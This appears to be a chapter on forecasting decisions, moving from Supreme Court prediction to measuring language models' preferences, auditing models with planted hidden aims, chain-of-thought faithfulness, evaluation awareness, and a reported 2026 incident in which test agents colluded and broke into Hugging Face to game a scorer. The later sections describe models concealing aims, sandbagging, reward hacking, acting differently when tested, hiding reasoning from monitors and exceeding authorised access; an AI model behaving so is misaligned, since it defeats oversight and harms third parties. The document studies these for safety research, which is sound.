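Kelly and Muzyka won FantasySCOTUS, a game that the law professor Josh Blackman started in 2009. Players predict each justice's vote, and the site combines their predictions into a crowd forecast. According to Reason (2011), 5,000 members made over 11,000 predictions on 81 cases in the first season, and the top-ranked players got more than 75% of cases right.

| Term | Cases the crowd predicted correctly |
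|---|---|
| OT2021 | 81% |
| OT2022 | 75% |
| OT2023 | 83% |
| OT2024 | 76% |

The differences look large but could easily be due to chance, because a term has fewer than 60 cases. In The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Blackman writes that the Court has become more predictable since the most recent appointments, with fewer votes in doubt. These four scores show no such trend. In 2017, he and his colleagues wrote that the Roberts Court seemed less predictable than the courts before it, although they were judging how well their random forest worked.

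Blackman also says that the best players have predicted up to 85% of cases correctly. Scores like this exaggerate skill when someone picks the best player after the term ends. Suppose 1,000 players each have a 75% chance of getting any case right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The luckiest will probably get at least 50 cases out of 55, or 91%, without being any better than the rest. Winning twice in a row, as Kelly did, is much better evidence of ability.

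The crowd predicted about 80% of individual votes in OT2024, more than Stiglitz's model did, but it predicted only 76% of cases to the model's 82%. In 2002, too, experts did better on votes and a model did better on cases. This time the difference in cases is tiny. Stiglitz breaks down both scores by how the Court divided in 54 cases, and the figures work out to 44 correct predictions for the model and 42 for the crowd. The model got one more 8–1 case and one more 7–2 case right, and the two did equally well on unanimous, 6–3 and 5–4 decisions. This difference is too small to establish that models now predict the Court's decisions better than people do.

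The crowd also had more information. FantasySCOTUS shows players what everyone else is predicting and lets them enter predictions until the Court releases its decision. They can read commentary after the argument, learn from other decisions that term and notice when a case is taking a long time. The predictions of Stiglitz's model were fixed when the argument ended, and the 83 experts of 2002 had to make theirs before it began. The crowd's higher scores are therefore not evidence that amateurs understand the Court better than experts do.

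### Language models with no special training

Training a model on the justices' votes takes data and expertise, so many lawyers will simply give the case papers to a general-purpose language model and ask what the Court will do. In *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?*, a study Stiglitz describes, Amit Haim and colleagues prompted several of these models to predict the OT2023 decisions. The models got between 76% and 82% of cases right, compared with the crowd's 83%. The Court had finished that term by the summer of 2024, so how much these scores mean depends heavily on whether each model's training data ended before the decisions were issued.

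Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the October 2025 term. All four came out before the term began, so their original training could not have included its results. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well. But Stillwell and Harrington concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability, because much of their accuracy on votes came from the justices' usual voting alignments rather than analysis of the case.

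Suppose a model predicts that the six conservative justices will vote to reverse and the three liberals will vote to affirm, and the Court reverses unanimously. The model is right about the outcome and six of the nine votes. It would get this score even if it had misread the legal issue on which all nine justices agreed. To test whether a model has learned anything from the papers, a researcher could compare it with a rule that uses only the political direction of the lower court's decision and each justice's usual side.

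The four models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. A forecaster who learns about the Court from news and commentary would probably make this mistake, because close political cases get most of the attention. In OT2024, 23 decisions were 9–0 and only nine were 6–3. Experts in 2002 did best on the technical procedural cases that a model based on coarse facts got wrong, and general language models seem to have a related weakness even though they can read the briefs. Newer models may be better at this, but a higher score on votes would not by itself show it.

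### Comparing forecasts made with different information

The scores come from different terms and from forecasters with different information, so the fairest comparisons are between forecasts of the same term made at the same stage. The 2002 trees can be compared with the 2002 experts, and Stiglitz's full model with the random forest limited to what was known at argument. The gap between his 82% and the 2002 experts' 59% could reflect 22 years of change on the Court and information from the argument, as well as forecasting skill. Case scores for any single term also have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points in either direction.

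| Term | Forecaster | Information available | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OT2002 | Classification trees | Six facts, before argument | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| OT2002 | Legal experts, counted separately | Anything, before argument | 67.9% | 59.1% |
| 1816–2015 | Random forest | Coded facts, including time since argument | 71.9% | 70.2% |
| 1816–2015 | More common outcome of the last ten terms | Past outcomes only | 66.2% | 67.5% |
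| OT2023 | FantasySCOTUS crowd | Anything, up to the decision | not given | 83% |
| OT2024 | Always guess reversal | None about the case | 65.5% | 73% |
| OT2024 | Stiglitz's model without argument | Briefs and lower court's decision | 70% | 71% |
| OT2024 | Random forest, restricted | Coded facts known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| OT2024 | Stiglitz's full model | Briefs, lower court's decision and argument | 74% | 82% |
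| OT2024 | FantasySCOTUS crowd | Anything, up to the decision | about 80% | 76% |

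## Measuring a language model's preferences from its choices and its statements

A researcher can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, whereas forecasters of the Supreme Court can't ask the justices to decide a case again. Each new conversation can start with no memory of the last, and the researcher can change a single detail, such as a name or a price, to see whether the answer changes. The work is also cheap. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, put thousands of choices to each of 20 models for about $800 in total.

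Sometimes a researcher can read the probabilities of a model's answers directly. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a score for every possible next token, which determines the probabilities. If the model has to answer with just "A" or "B", the gap between the two scores shows how strongly it favors one answer. Buchanan and Foster read the scores of seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models in their study, they had to ask each question at least 20 times and count the answers.

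The probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers matter because a single answer doesn't show how strong a preference is. If a researcher sets a model to always give its most probable answer, a model that assigns A a probability of 51% will choose A every time, just like one that assigns it 99%.

A language model may not have a single set of preferences, which is the main difficulty in measuring them. It learned from text by many people with different values, and small changes in wording can change its answers. "Preference" here means a steady disposition to choose one thing over another, as Wang and colleagues use the word. This definition leaves open whether the model feels anything.

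### From pairs of options to a scale

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic coffee mug or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which was preferable, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, so by default they used about 9,000, choosing new pairs as the answers came in. They asked about each pair ten times in each order.

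Many models favour an option because of its position in the list. A researcher can check for this by asking a model many times which of two projects it would fund, then repeating the questions with the options reversed.

| Choice | Picks the clinic when it comes first | Picks the clinic when it comes second | Preference for the clinic, corrected for order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic or library | 80% | 20% | 50% |
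| Clinic or car park | 95% | 60% | 84% |

When asked to choose between a clinic and a library, the model picks whichever is listed first 80% of the time. A researcher who always listed the clinic first would have measured an 80% preference for it, and asking another 10,000 times would have made that figure more precise without correcting for the effect of order. Order also affects the choice between a clinic and a car park, but the model picks the clinic more often in either order.

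To get the last column, take the log-odds of choosing the clinic in each order, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), and separate them into two parts:

preference = ½ (L when first + L when second)

position effect = ½ (L when first − L when second)

For the library, the log-odds are 1.39 and −1.39, so the preference is 0 and the position effect is 1.39. For the car park, they are 2.94 and 0.41, so the preference is 1.67 (which converts back to 84%) and the position effect is 1.27. Buchanan and Foster use the same correction. Researchers should vary the wording too, but unlike the two possible orders, the possible wordings are unlimited, so researchers can never be sure they have averaged out the effect of wording.

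The next step is to fit a choice model. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², which measures how much that value fluctuates between answers:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

If x has an average value of 1, y has an average value of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or 84%. This rule is similar to the logit rule, but it allows the model's answers to be steadier about some outcomes than about others.

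Like an ideal-point model, this one will produce values even from random answers, so the researchers checked for cycles. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. For the largest language models, the rate was below 1%. They also used the fitted values to predict the choice within pairs they had left out of the fit. The predictions matched GPT-4o's usual choice for 92.0% of these pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Predictions were generally more accurate for more capable models.

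GPT-4o made its more common choice for each pair 90.3% of the time on average. The simulated random model averaged 58.7%, because 20 coin tosses seldom split exactly evenly. Position effects can't explain these results. Each option came first in half the questions, so a model that always answered "A" would choose each option ten times out of 20.

### What a good fit leaves open

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. The evidence that models have a consistent ranking is strong, but they may be ranking the descriptions of outcomes rather than the outcomes themselves. A model that always chose the description with the more pleasant words would never produce a cycle, and its fitted values would predict the left-out choices almost perfectly, because those choices use the same 500 descriptions in the same format.

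A better test is to describe the same thing in different words. In an informal experiment with a similar method, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest among several groups of immigrants and "illegal aliens" near the bottom. The two phrases usually refer to the same people, so the model's choices depended on the label, at least in this case.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple statistical models to predict each outcome's fitted value from a language model's internal activity while it processed that outcome's description. For the smallest Llama model they tried, the predictions were little better than chance, but for larger models they were nearly as accurate as the fitted values themselves. This shows that the preference order doesn't arise only when a model has to pick A or B. It doesn't rule out the pleasant-words explanation, because the internal activity could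 reflect the description's tone.

The most publicised figures were exchange rates between human lives. By this method, GPT-4o appeared to value one Nigerian life about as much as 20 American lives. One of the researchers later said that the rates came much closer to one to one when models could reason before answering. If so, the original figures describe answers given without reasoning and are a poor guide to what a model would do after working through a real decision.

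Wang and colleagues object that the models' choices had no consequences. When a model "chose" a 10% fall in global poverty over a kayak, neither outcome followed. People often answer hypothetical questions differently from how they act when the choice is real, and the same might be true of models.

### Making models do what they choose

Wang and colleagues therefore had models perform the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 10 or 20 temperatures. Three of the six tasks were tedious, and three were creative, such as inventing joke meanings for acronyms. A model that only preferred short answers would choose the shorter version equally often for both kinds of task. The researchers compared tasks at matching answer lengths and found that most models chose the shorter version more often when the task was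 tedious.

This gap was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned before answering and 0.58 among nine that didn't reason, though the weaker correlation could be chance with so few models. A dislike of tedium would explain the gap, but so would an expectation of making mistakes in a long list of conversions. As with the drug-approval committee member's vote, the choice alone doesn't show whether the reason was a value or a belief.

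In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora, and the researchers placed them in categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. Models tended to like explaining concepts, and all 20 avoided ethical judgments and product recommendations. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect was 310 points on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rate players. A gap of d points means the favoured option wins with probability

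1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For 310 points, this is about 86%. Wang and colleagues call the avoidance "covert sycophancy" because a model can spare a user's feelings by answering something else.

A third experiment offered models tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of work from 44 occupations. The models tended to choose professional and technical work over real estate. The researchers cut each answer off at 300 tokens to save money, but didn't tell the models this before they chose.

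When the model has to perform the task it chooses, its choice is more than a hypothetical answer. Money gave Andreoni and Miller's students a reason to choose carefully, but it is less clear that having to perform the task gives the model one. The task is a reward or a penalty only if the model already cares which task it does, which is what the experiment is meant to test.

The order of the options also had a large effect in these experiments. For GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 Elo points, which means that it would choose the first of two equally attractive tasks at odds of 257 to 1. Such a model may still have preferences, but only extremely strong ones would overcome the effect of order.

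Position effects complicate the finding that more capable models are more consistent. In the experiment with questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. When Wang and colleagues left out six models with strong position effects, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For GDPval tasks, leaving out such models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with 13 models.

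Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all 20 models because they consider cycles incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for someone who has to rely on the model's choices, but someone trying to learn its values needs to know whether better models have more orderly preferences or are just less affected by the order of a list.

### Where position and wording decide

Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, giving the expected return and risk (standard deviation) of each. Sometimes both options were the same portfolio, so only position could affect the choice. Gemma 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet chose the same position almost every time.

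When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all 12 models favoured it. For the seven open-weight models, the researchers also counted how often a model chose the same position after the portfolios were swapped, which means that position decided the choice.

| Type of choice | Share decided by position |
|---|---|
| One portfolio is better on both return and risk | 0% |
| One portfolio has a higher return but also a higher risk | 14% |
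| The two portfolios are about equally attractive to the model | 42% |

The 0% comes from 1,260 comparisons, so position effects don't override every preference. They matter most when a model has little reason to choose one option over the other, as with the shoppers who chose among identical stockings. But 14% is a substantial share of the choices that require a judgment about risk, which are the ones an investor would want to forecast.

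The models also rarely produced cycles, but the strength of their preferences was unstable. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two, the odds between the original two changed for every model, which the logit rule doesn't allow. A forecaster can therefore be more confident about which option a model favours than about the exact probability that it will choose that option.

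To estimate attitudes to risk, they gave each portfolio the value

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β (beta) measures risk aversion. A second parameter, κ (kappa), plays the same role as the precision λ in the logit rule. Every model had a positive β, so all were averse to risk, but the largest estimate was nearly four times the smallest.

They then repeated the experiment with the open-weight models using two other prompts, one that presented the portfolios as a compact list and one that described them in more neutral sentences. The model that looked most cautious was Ministral 3 with the original prompt, Gemma 2 with the list and the smaller Llama 3.1 with the neutral sentences. For the smaller Llama model, β fell about sixtyfold, from 0.0091 with the original prompt to 0.00015 with the list.

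That drop looks like a complete change of character, but a worked example suggests otherwise. Suppose a model has to choose between a safer portfolio, with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one with 12% and 35%. The estimates of β and κ imply these chances of choosing the riskier portfolio, after correcting for position:

| Prompt | Gemma 4 (31B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
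|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 46% |
| Compact list | 85% | 53% |
| Neutral sentences | 76% | 50% |

Gemma chooses the riskier portfolio most of the time with any of the three prompts. Llama barely favors the safer portfolio with the original prompt and switches to favoring the riskier one with the list, so its estimated β looks precise but describes choices that are split almost evenly. If a researcher set Llama to give its most probable answer, it would choose the safer portfolio every time with the original prompt and the riskier one every time with the list, and the researcher might conclude that its values had reversed. The prompts would make more difference for portfolios that differ more in risk.

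### Comparing statements with choices

People's stated reasons can differ from what influences their choices, and researchers have looked for a similar gap in language models. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 questions about general principles, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and asked models ten paraphrases of each. They also gave the models specific situations in which the same principles should apply. They started a new conversation for each prompt because a model that has just stated a principle tends to stay consistent with it.

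Gu and colleagues measured the gap between a model's statements and its choices as the difference between how often it followed a principle in its general answers and in specific situations. If a model endorsed the principle in 90% of its general answers but followed it in 50% of the situations, the gap would be 0.4. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They concluded that a minor change in a prompt can often reverse a model's choice.

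Some of these gaps don't show inconsistency. Someone can accept sacrificing one life to save five but refuse to sacrifice two, as in the situation where a self-driving car could save five pedestrians by hitting two other people. Another general question was whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, and the matching situations had the model play a character and pick a date. The general answer is a belief about people, while the choice of date is a guess about one fictional person. Wang and colleagues add that the specific situations were hypothetical, so the study compared two kinds of statement.

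Forcing a choice creates another problem, because a model with no inclination either way must still pick an answer. To test whether models avoid gender stereotypes, Gu and colleagues asked them to complete a sentence about what a nurse said with "she" or "he". A model that favored neither pronoun could show that it was even-handed only by varying its answers.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much forced choices affect the measured gap between a model's stated values and its choices. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, and ranked the values by how often each won. They then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas, one of which grew out of the question "Would you lie to save a sick child?" They compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which depends only on the order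 of the values.

When models had to choose one option every time, this correlation varied widely between models and was only about 0.2 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The researchers then let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation rose to about 0.7 for Llama and also rose markedly across the models as a group. Llama's choices in the dilemmas were the same as before, so its original correlation was low partly because it had to rank values between which it had no firm preference.

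Even the model that gave the fewest neutral answers gave them in 48.2% of the abstract comparisons, and at least one model gave only neutral answers. These answers help a forecaster see which of a model's stated preferences are too weak to predict much.

When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Many models gave so few definite answers that the ranking was based on very little evidence, so the low correlation doesn't show that their values were unconnected to their choices. But allowing neutral answers may be closer to ordinary use, where a model can often ask for more information or decline to take a side. A forecast from forced choices would then predict a decision where the model might make none.

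Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make the models' choices match their stated rankings better by instructing each model to follow its own ranking before it faced the dilemmas. The results were inconsistent. For many models the match got worse, and for the Claude models it consistently did. One possible reason is that a list of 16 values is hard to apply. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work by Andy Liu and others, in which similar instructions improved the match by about 23% for a set of three values but only about 4% for a set of six.

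### Whether preferences carry over to new settings

Some of a language model's choices reflect preferences that can be used for prediction, while others are products of the prompt. The order of the options didn't decide any of the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio was clearly better. Twenty models from ten providers also ranked kinds of question in similar orders (the median rank correlation between two models was 0.79), which an artefact of a single model's training would not explain. But when a model is close to indifferent, the order or wording of the options can decide the answer, and a forced choice makes that answer look like a preference.

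If a preference belongs to the model rather than the prompt, it should persist when the task or format changes. Most of the successful predictions so far, however, come from the same setting as the original measurements. For example, GPT-4o's 92.0% is for new pairings of outcomes the model had already compared.

Buchanan and Foster trained a copy of Llama 3.1 to have a chosen level of risk aversion (β = 0.0045) and recovered a β of 0.00456 from choices they hadn't used in training. This shows that their method can find a preference the model has, but the new choices were still between portfolios in the same format.

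All four models that were allowed to reason before choosing remained averse to risk. Their risk aversion, measured by β, fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 for the smaller Llama model and rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097 for Gemma 2. Reasoning didn't remove position effects either. Llama's rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log-odds, enough to make it choose the first of two equally attractive portfolios 93% of the time.

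Wang and colleagues ran a more demanding test by also recording what models did when free to do anything. The 20 models wrote 400 essays on any subject they chose, and another model labelled 84% of them "contemplative". The researchers turned some of this free writing into questions that might have prompted it, mixed them with the questions from Quora and let the models choose. Nearly every model preferred these questions to the ones from Quora. The models' free writing therefore predicted which questions they chose to answer, although these questions may have differed from the human ones in ways other than subject.

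The preference for contemplation carried over less well to free time with a computer and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Models also agreed less about which jobs to do than about which questions to answer. The median correlation between their rankings of industries was 0.53.

Wang and colleagues summarise two other studies from 2026. Huang and others found that different models state almost identical values but often don't act on them. Zhou and Ackerman tried to get better work out of models by offering them things they had seemed to prefer, and found no reliable effect. A person who would choose $100 over $50 will usually also work harder for $100, so economists can use one kind of choice to predict the other. Forecasters can't yet assume that link for a language model and need to test it in the setting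 where the model will be used.

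## Testing inferences about a language model's aims against known answers

Nobody can check an inference about a judge's values against the truth. Researchers can get closer with a language model by training an aim into it, keeping that aim secret from a group of investigators, and seeing whether the investigators find it. Researchers call this an auditing game.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model an objective and trained it to conceal that objective. The objective was a form of reward hacking, earning a high score in training without doing what the score is meant to measure. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). In a separate experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only send prompts and read the replies failed to identify the models that deliberately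 did badly on tests.

A test with four teams and one model is small, and a team can't repeat it after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine.

### Finding a planted behaviour

Each of the 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues made four models with each behaviour. They planted it with either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it, then used a milder or a stricter form of training to stop the model from admitting it.

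The investigator, a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. It examined every model 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and an adjustment to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
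| Conversation and summaries of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a batch of replies whose opening words a helper model had chosen | 51.6% |
| Conversation and a batch of messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Conversation and a batch of raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

A helper model wrote the varied prompts for the three most successful methods. When the investigator had to apply the same techniques itself, it did no better than with conversation alone. It often ignored the techniques or tried prompts that revealed little. The variety of situations seems to have mattered more than the technique, which fits Amin and Singh's finding that well-chosen new mazes reveal more about an agent's rewards.

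Tools that give access to a model's internal activity raised the success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to investigate. On models with the stricter training against admissions, they lowered it by three or four percentage points.

The attempt to make models more honest did worst because the adjusted models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following up these false confessions. Like any stated reason, a confession is informative only if models without the fault are less likely to make it than models with the fault.

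The investigator also failed when it had good evidence but no good hypothesis. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Although the test summaries described this planted behaviour directly, the investigator repeatedly mistook it for sycophancy, a habit of telling users what they want to hear. Evidence can't raise the probability of an explanation that the observer hasn't considered, as with the judge who may have sided with whoever won in the lower court.

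### What a success rate leaves out

The averages combine very different success rates for different behaviours. Using conversation alone, the investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. It found scepticism about AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts on one version of the sceptical model, because the scepticism appears only when someone brings up specific legislation. Each percentage in the table is based on hundreds of attempts, but they cover only 14 behaviours, so the rate for another behaviour could be very different.

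The success rate also depended heavily on how researchers had trained the model. Averaged across the tools, it was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against admissions, and 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stricter training.

These rates affect how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit would find such an aim 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the probability falls to

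(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

With a 22.2% success rate, it falls only to 8%. An observer who doesn't know which kind of model they are examining can't tell which figure to use.

The example assumes no false alarms, but the experiment doesn't show how common they are, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the investigator always made ten guesses. An observer of an unfamiliar model would also have ten guesses but, without an answer key, couldn't tell which, if any, was right.

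Finding a behaviour is also easier than finding the aim behind it. A model that always flatters its users might be pursuing their approval, or it might have a habit with no further goal. The answer key records the behaviour the researchers trained into the model, and they confirmed that the trained model showed it more than the original did. But more than one reward function can fit that behaviour, and the key doesn't establish which of them, if any, describes the model.

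### Whether planted aims resemble natural ones

Aims that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that they gave each model a short, narrow course of extra training. Research by Julian Minder and colleagues suggests that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. An aim that developed gradually over much longer and more varied training might not leave such a compact trace.

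Some of the investigator's successes came from traces left by the training method. By having models continue raw text, the investigator found at least 82.6% of the behaviours planted with documents, which are also raw text, but a much smaller share in models trained on conversations. When the model that praises Anthropic researchers had to write a user's message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator learned from this what to test, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. A model that had come to favour a group by accident might have no such training examples to reproduce.

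In another respect, aims that a model acquires by accident could be easier to find, because the model might have had no training in hiding them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their models confessed to the behaviour when asked, so they trained the models not to.

Aims that researchers deliberately plant in a model give better evidence about the methods of investigation than about the models people use. An observer shouldn't trust a method to rule out other aims if it misses a planted one. Even a method that finds the planted aim may depend on a trace that an aim nobody planted would lack.

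### Checking written reasoning with hints

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer. Researchers can test this much as Nisbett and Wilson tested people's explanations, by introducing an influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

Researchers first ask a model a multiple-choice question. Then they ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now chooses C more often, the hint caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor.

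Suppose the model chooses C 10% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it. If the hint never puts the model off C, the share of its C answers that depend on the hint is

(0.60 − 0.10) / 0.60 ≈ 83%

Now suppose the chain of thought mentions the hint in 30% of the C answers. The researchers can't tell exactly which C answers depended on the hint, because the model would sometimes have chosen C anyway. But even if every mention is in an answer that the hint changed, the model mentioned the hint in only 30/83, or 36%, of those answers.

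Chen and colleagues published their tests in 2025 as *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Later work suggests that a model's rate of faithfulness varies. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that it depends on how the cue reaches the model. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), faithfulness can also differ between a model's thinking text and its final answer, so someone who sees only the answer may miss an influence that the thinking text reveals.

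The researchers also have to decide what counts as a mention. A model might write "the professor says C, but I'll work it out myself" and then choose C because of the professor. Counting this as faithful would raise the score without making the explanation more accurate.

A hint test measures omissions under favourable conditions, since the researchers know exactly what to look for, while in ordinary use nobody has a list of possible influences. But a hint can also be unusually easy to leave out, because a model can adopt someone else's answer without working anything out. A complicated plan is more likely to appear in the text if the model needs to write down intermediate steps to carry it out.

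This is less reassuring if models no longer need to write those steps. Davies and Bearman (2026) examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published about their models' reasoning in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that Astra could complete many more tasks without one. Google DeepMind called monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", although it still found the reasoning readable and informative.

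Davies and Bearman separate several conditions that are easy to confuse. A model has to produce a chain of thought and need it for hard problems, people have to be able to read it, and it has to match the computation that produced the answer. A clear, fluent chain of thought may not match that computation. The companies mostly use their own private tests, so outsiders can't easily repeat the results or compare one company's models with another's.

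### Tests that a model can recognise

A model's answers to a researcher may be a biased sample of its behaviour, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange arose from a genuine need or someone had constructed it to examine a model. The transcript's score was the share of the model's answers that pointed to a test.

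Li and colleagues then calculated the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random transcript from real use, counting ties as half. A model that guessed would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. In all three families of commercial models, the newest model did best.

This measures what models can do when asked directly, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. Many of the test transcripts were also short questions and answers, which may simply look like exam questions. All the models tended to judge transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, so a careless mixture of transcripts can change which model appears most aware.

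Other evidence doesn't depend on asking the models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical test on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones better than chance. Li and colleagues also cite several experiments in which changing the internal activity related to test awareness changed how safely a model behaved. These experiments matter more to an observer, because recognizing a test alone would do no harm if models behaved the same way regardless.

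If a model recognises a test, the results can be biased in either direction. The model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing in the simulation is real.

| | Harmful acts in tests it recognises | Harmful acts in tests it doesn't recognise | Rate across all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that behaves well when it recognises a test | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Model that treats a recognised test as a game | 10% | 0.5% | 8.1% |

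If each model behaves in real use as it does in tests it takes to be real, the model that looks eight times as dangerous is actually ten times safer. Federal Reserve officials pose a similar problem because they spoke differently once they expected others to read the transcripts.

An observer might try to solve this by discarding the tests in which the model's reasoning mentions being tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in up to a third of the runs in one set of tests, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. But these figures are lower limits on how often the models recognised a test, because a model can recognise one without writing so. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time. The rate for Sonnet 4.5 might therefore have risen both because the model recognised more tests and because it became more likely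 to mention them.

Discarding those runs could also introduce a new bias. The tests that models find most suspicious may be those that offer the most tempting opportunities to misbehave, so the remaining tests would provide little evidence of how the model handles temptation. One outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's aims because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

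### Inferring motive after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The main model was a research model that, as far as the outside investigators could tell, nobody had built to display dangerous behaviour. So the investigators had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents did and wrote, with no known answer to check their conclusions against.

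The investigators were two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files. (Like "preference" earlier, "wanted" and "believed" here imply nothing about feelings.)

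METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass without solving the task as intended, rather than to steal the answers, which would be an obvious explanation. The investigators had AI models classify the reasons that 100 agents gave around the time most of them joined the attack. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
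|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts can't distinguish between the two leading explanations, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have expressed both. The models also classified each agent's main reason as the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR warns that the two were often hard to tell apart, since records of other attempts might also show how the scorer worked. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. The 100 agents were not a random sample, and those that joined earlier or later may have had different reasons.

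The agents' beliefs about their tasks are better evidence for METR's conclusion. Many had tasks they could not complete in the intended way, and many had become very confident of this. An agent that thinks no solution exists has little reason to steal one. Before the attack, the agents had also spent much of their joint effort on ways to fool the scorer.

The agents' mistaken beliefs matter just as much. They had already found answers that would have earned full marks, but they wrongly thought the scorer would also check how they had found them. Their written reasoning showed this mistake, but an observer who saw only their actions and assumed they understood the scorer might have concluded that they didn't care about passing.

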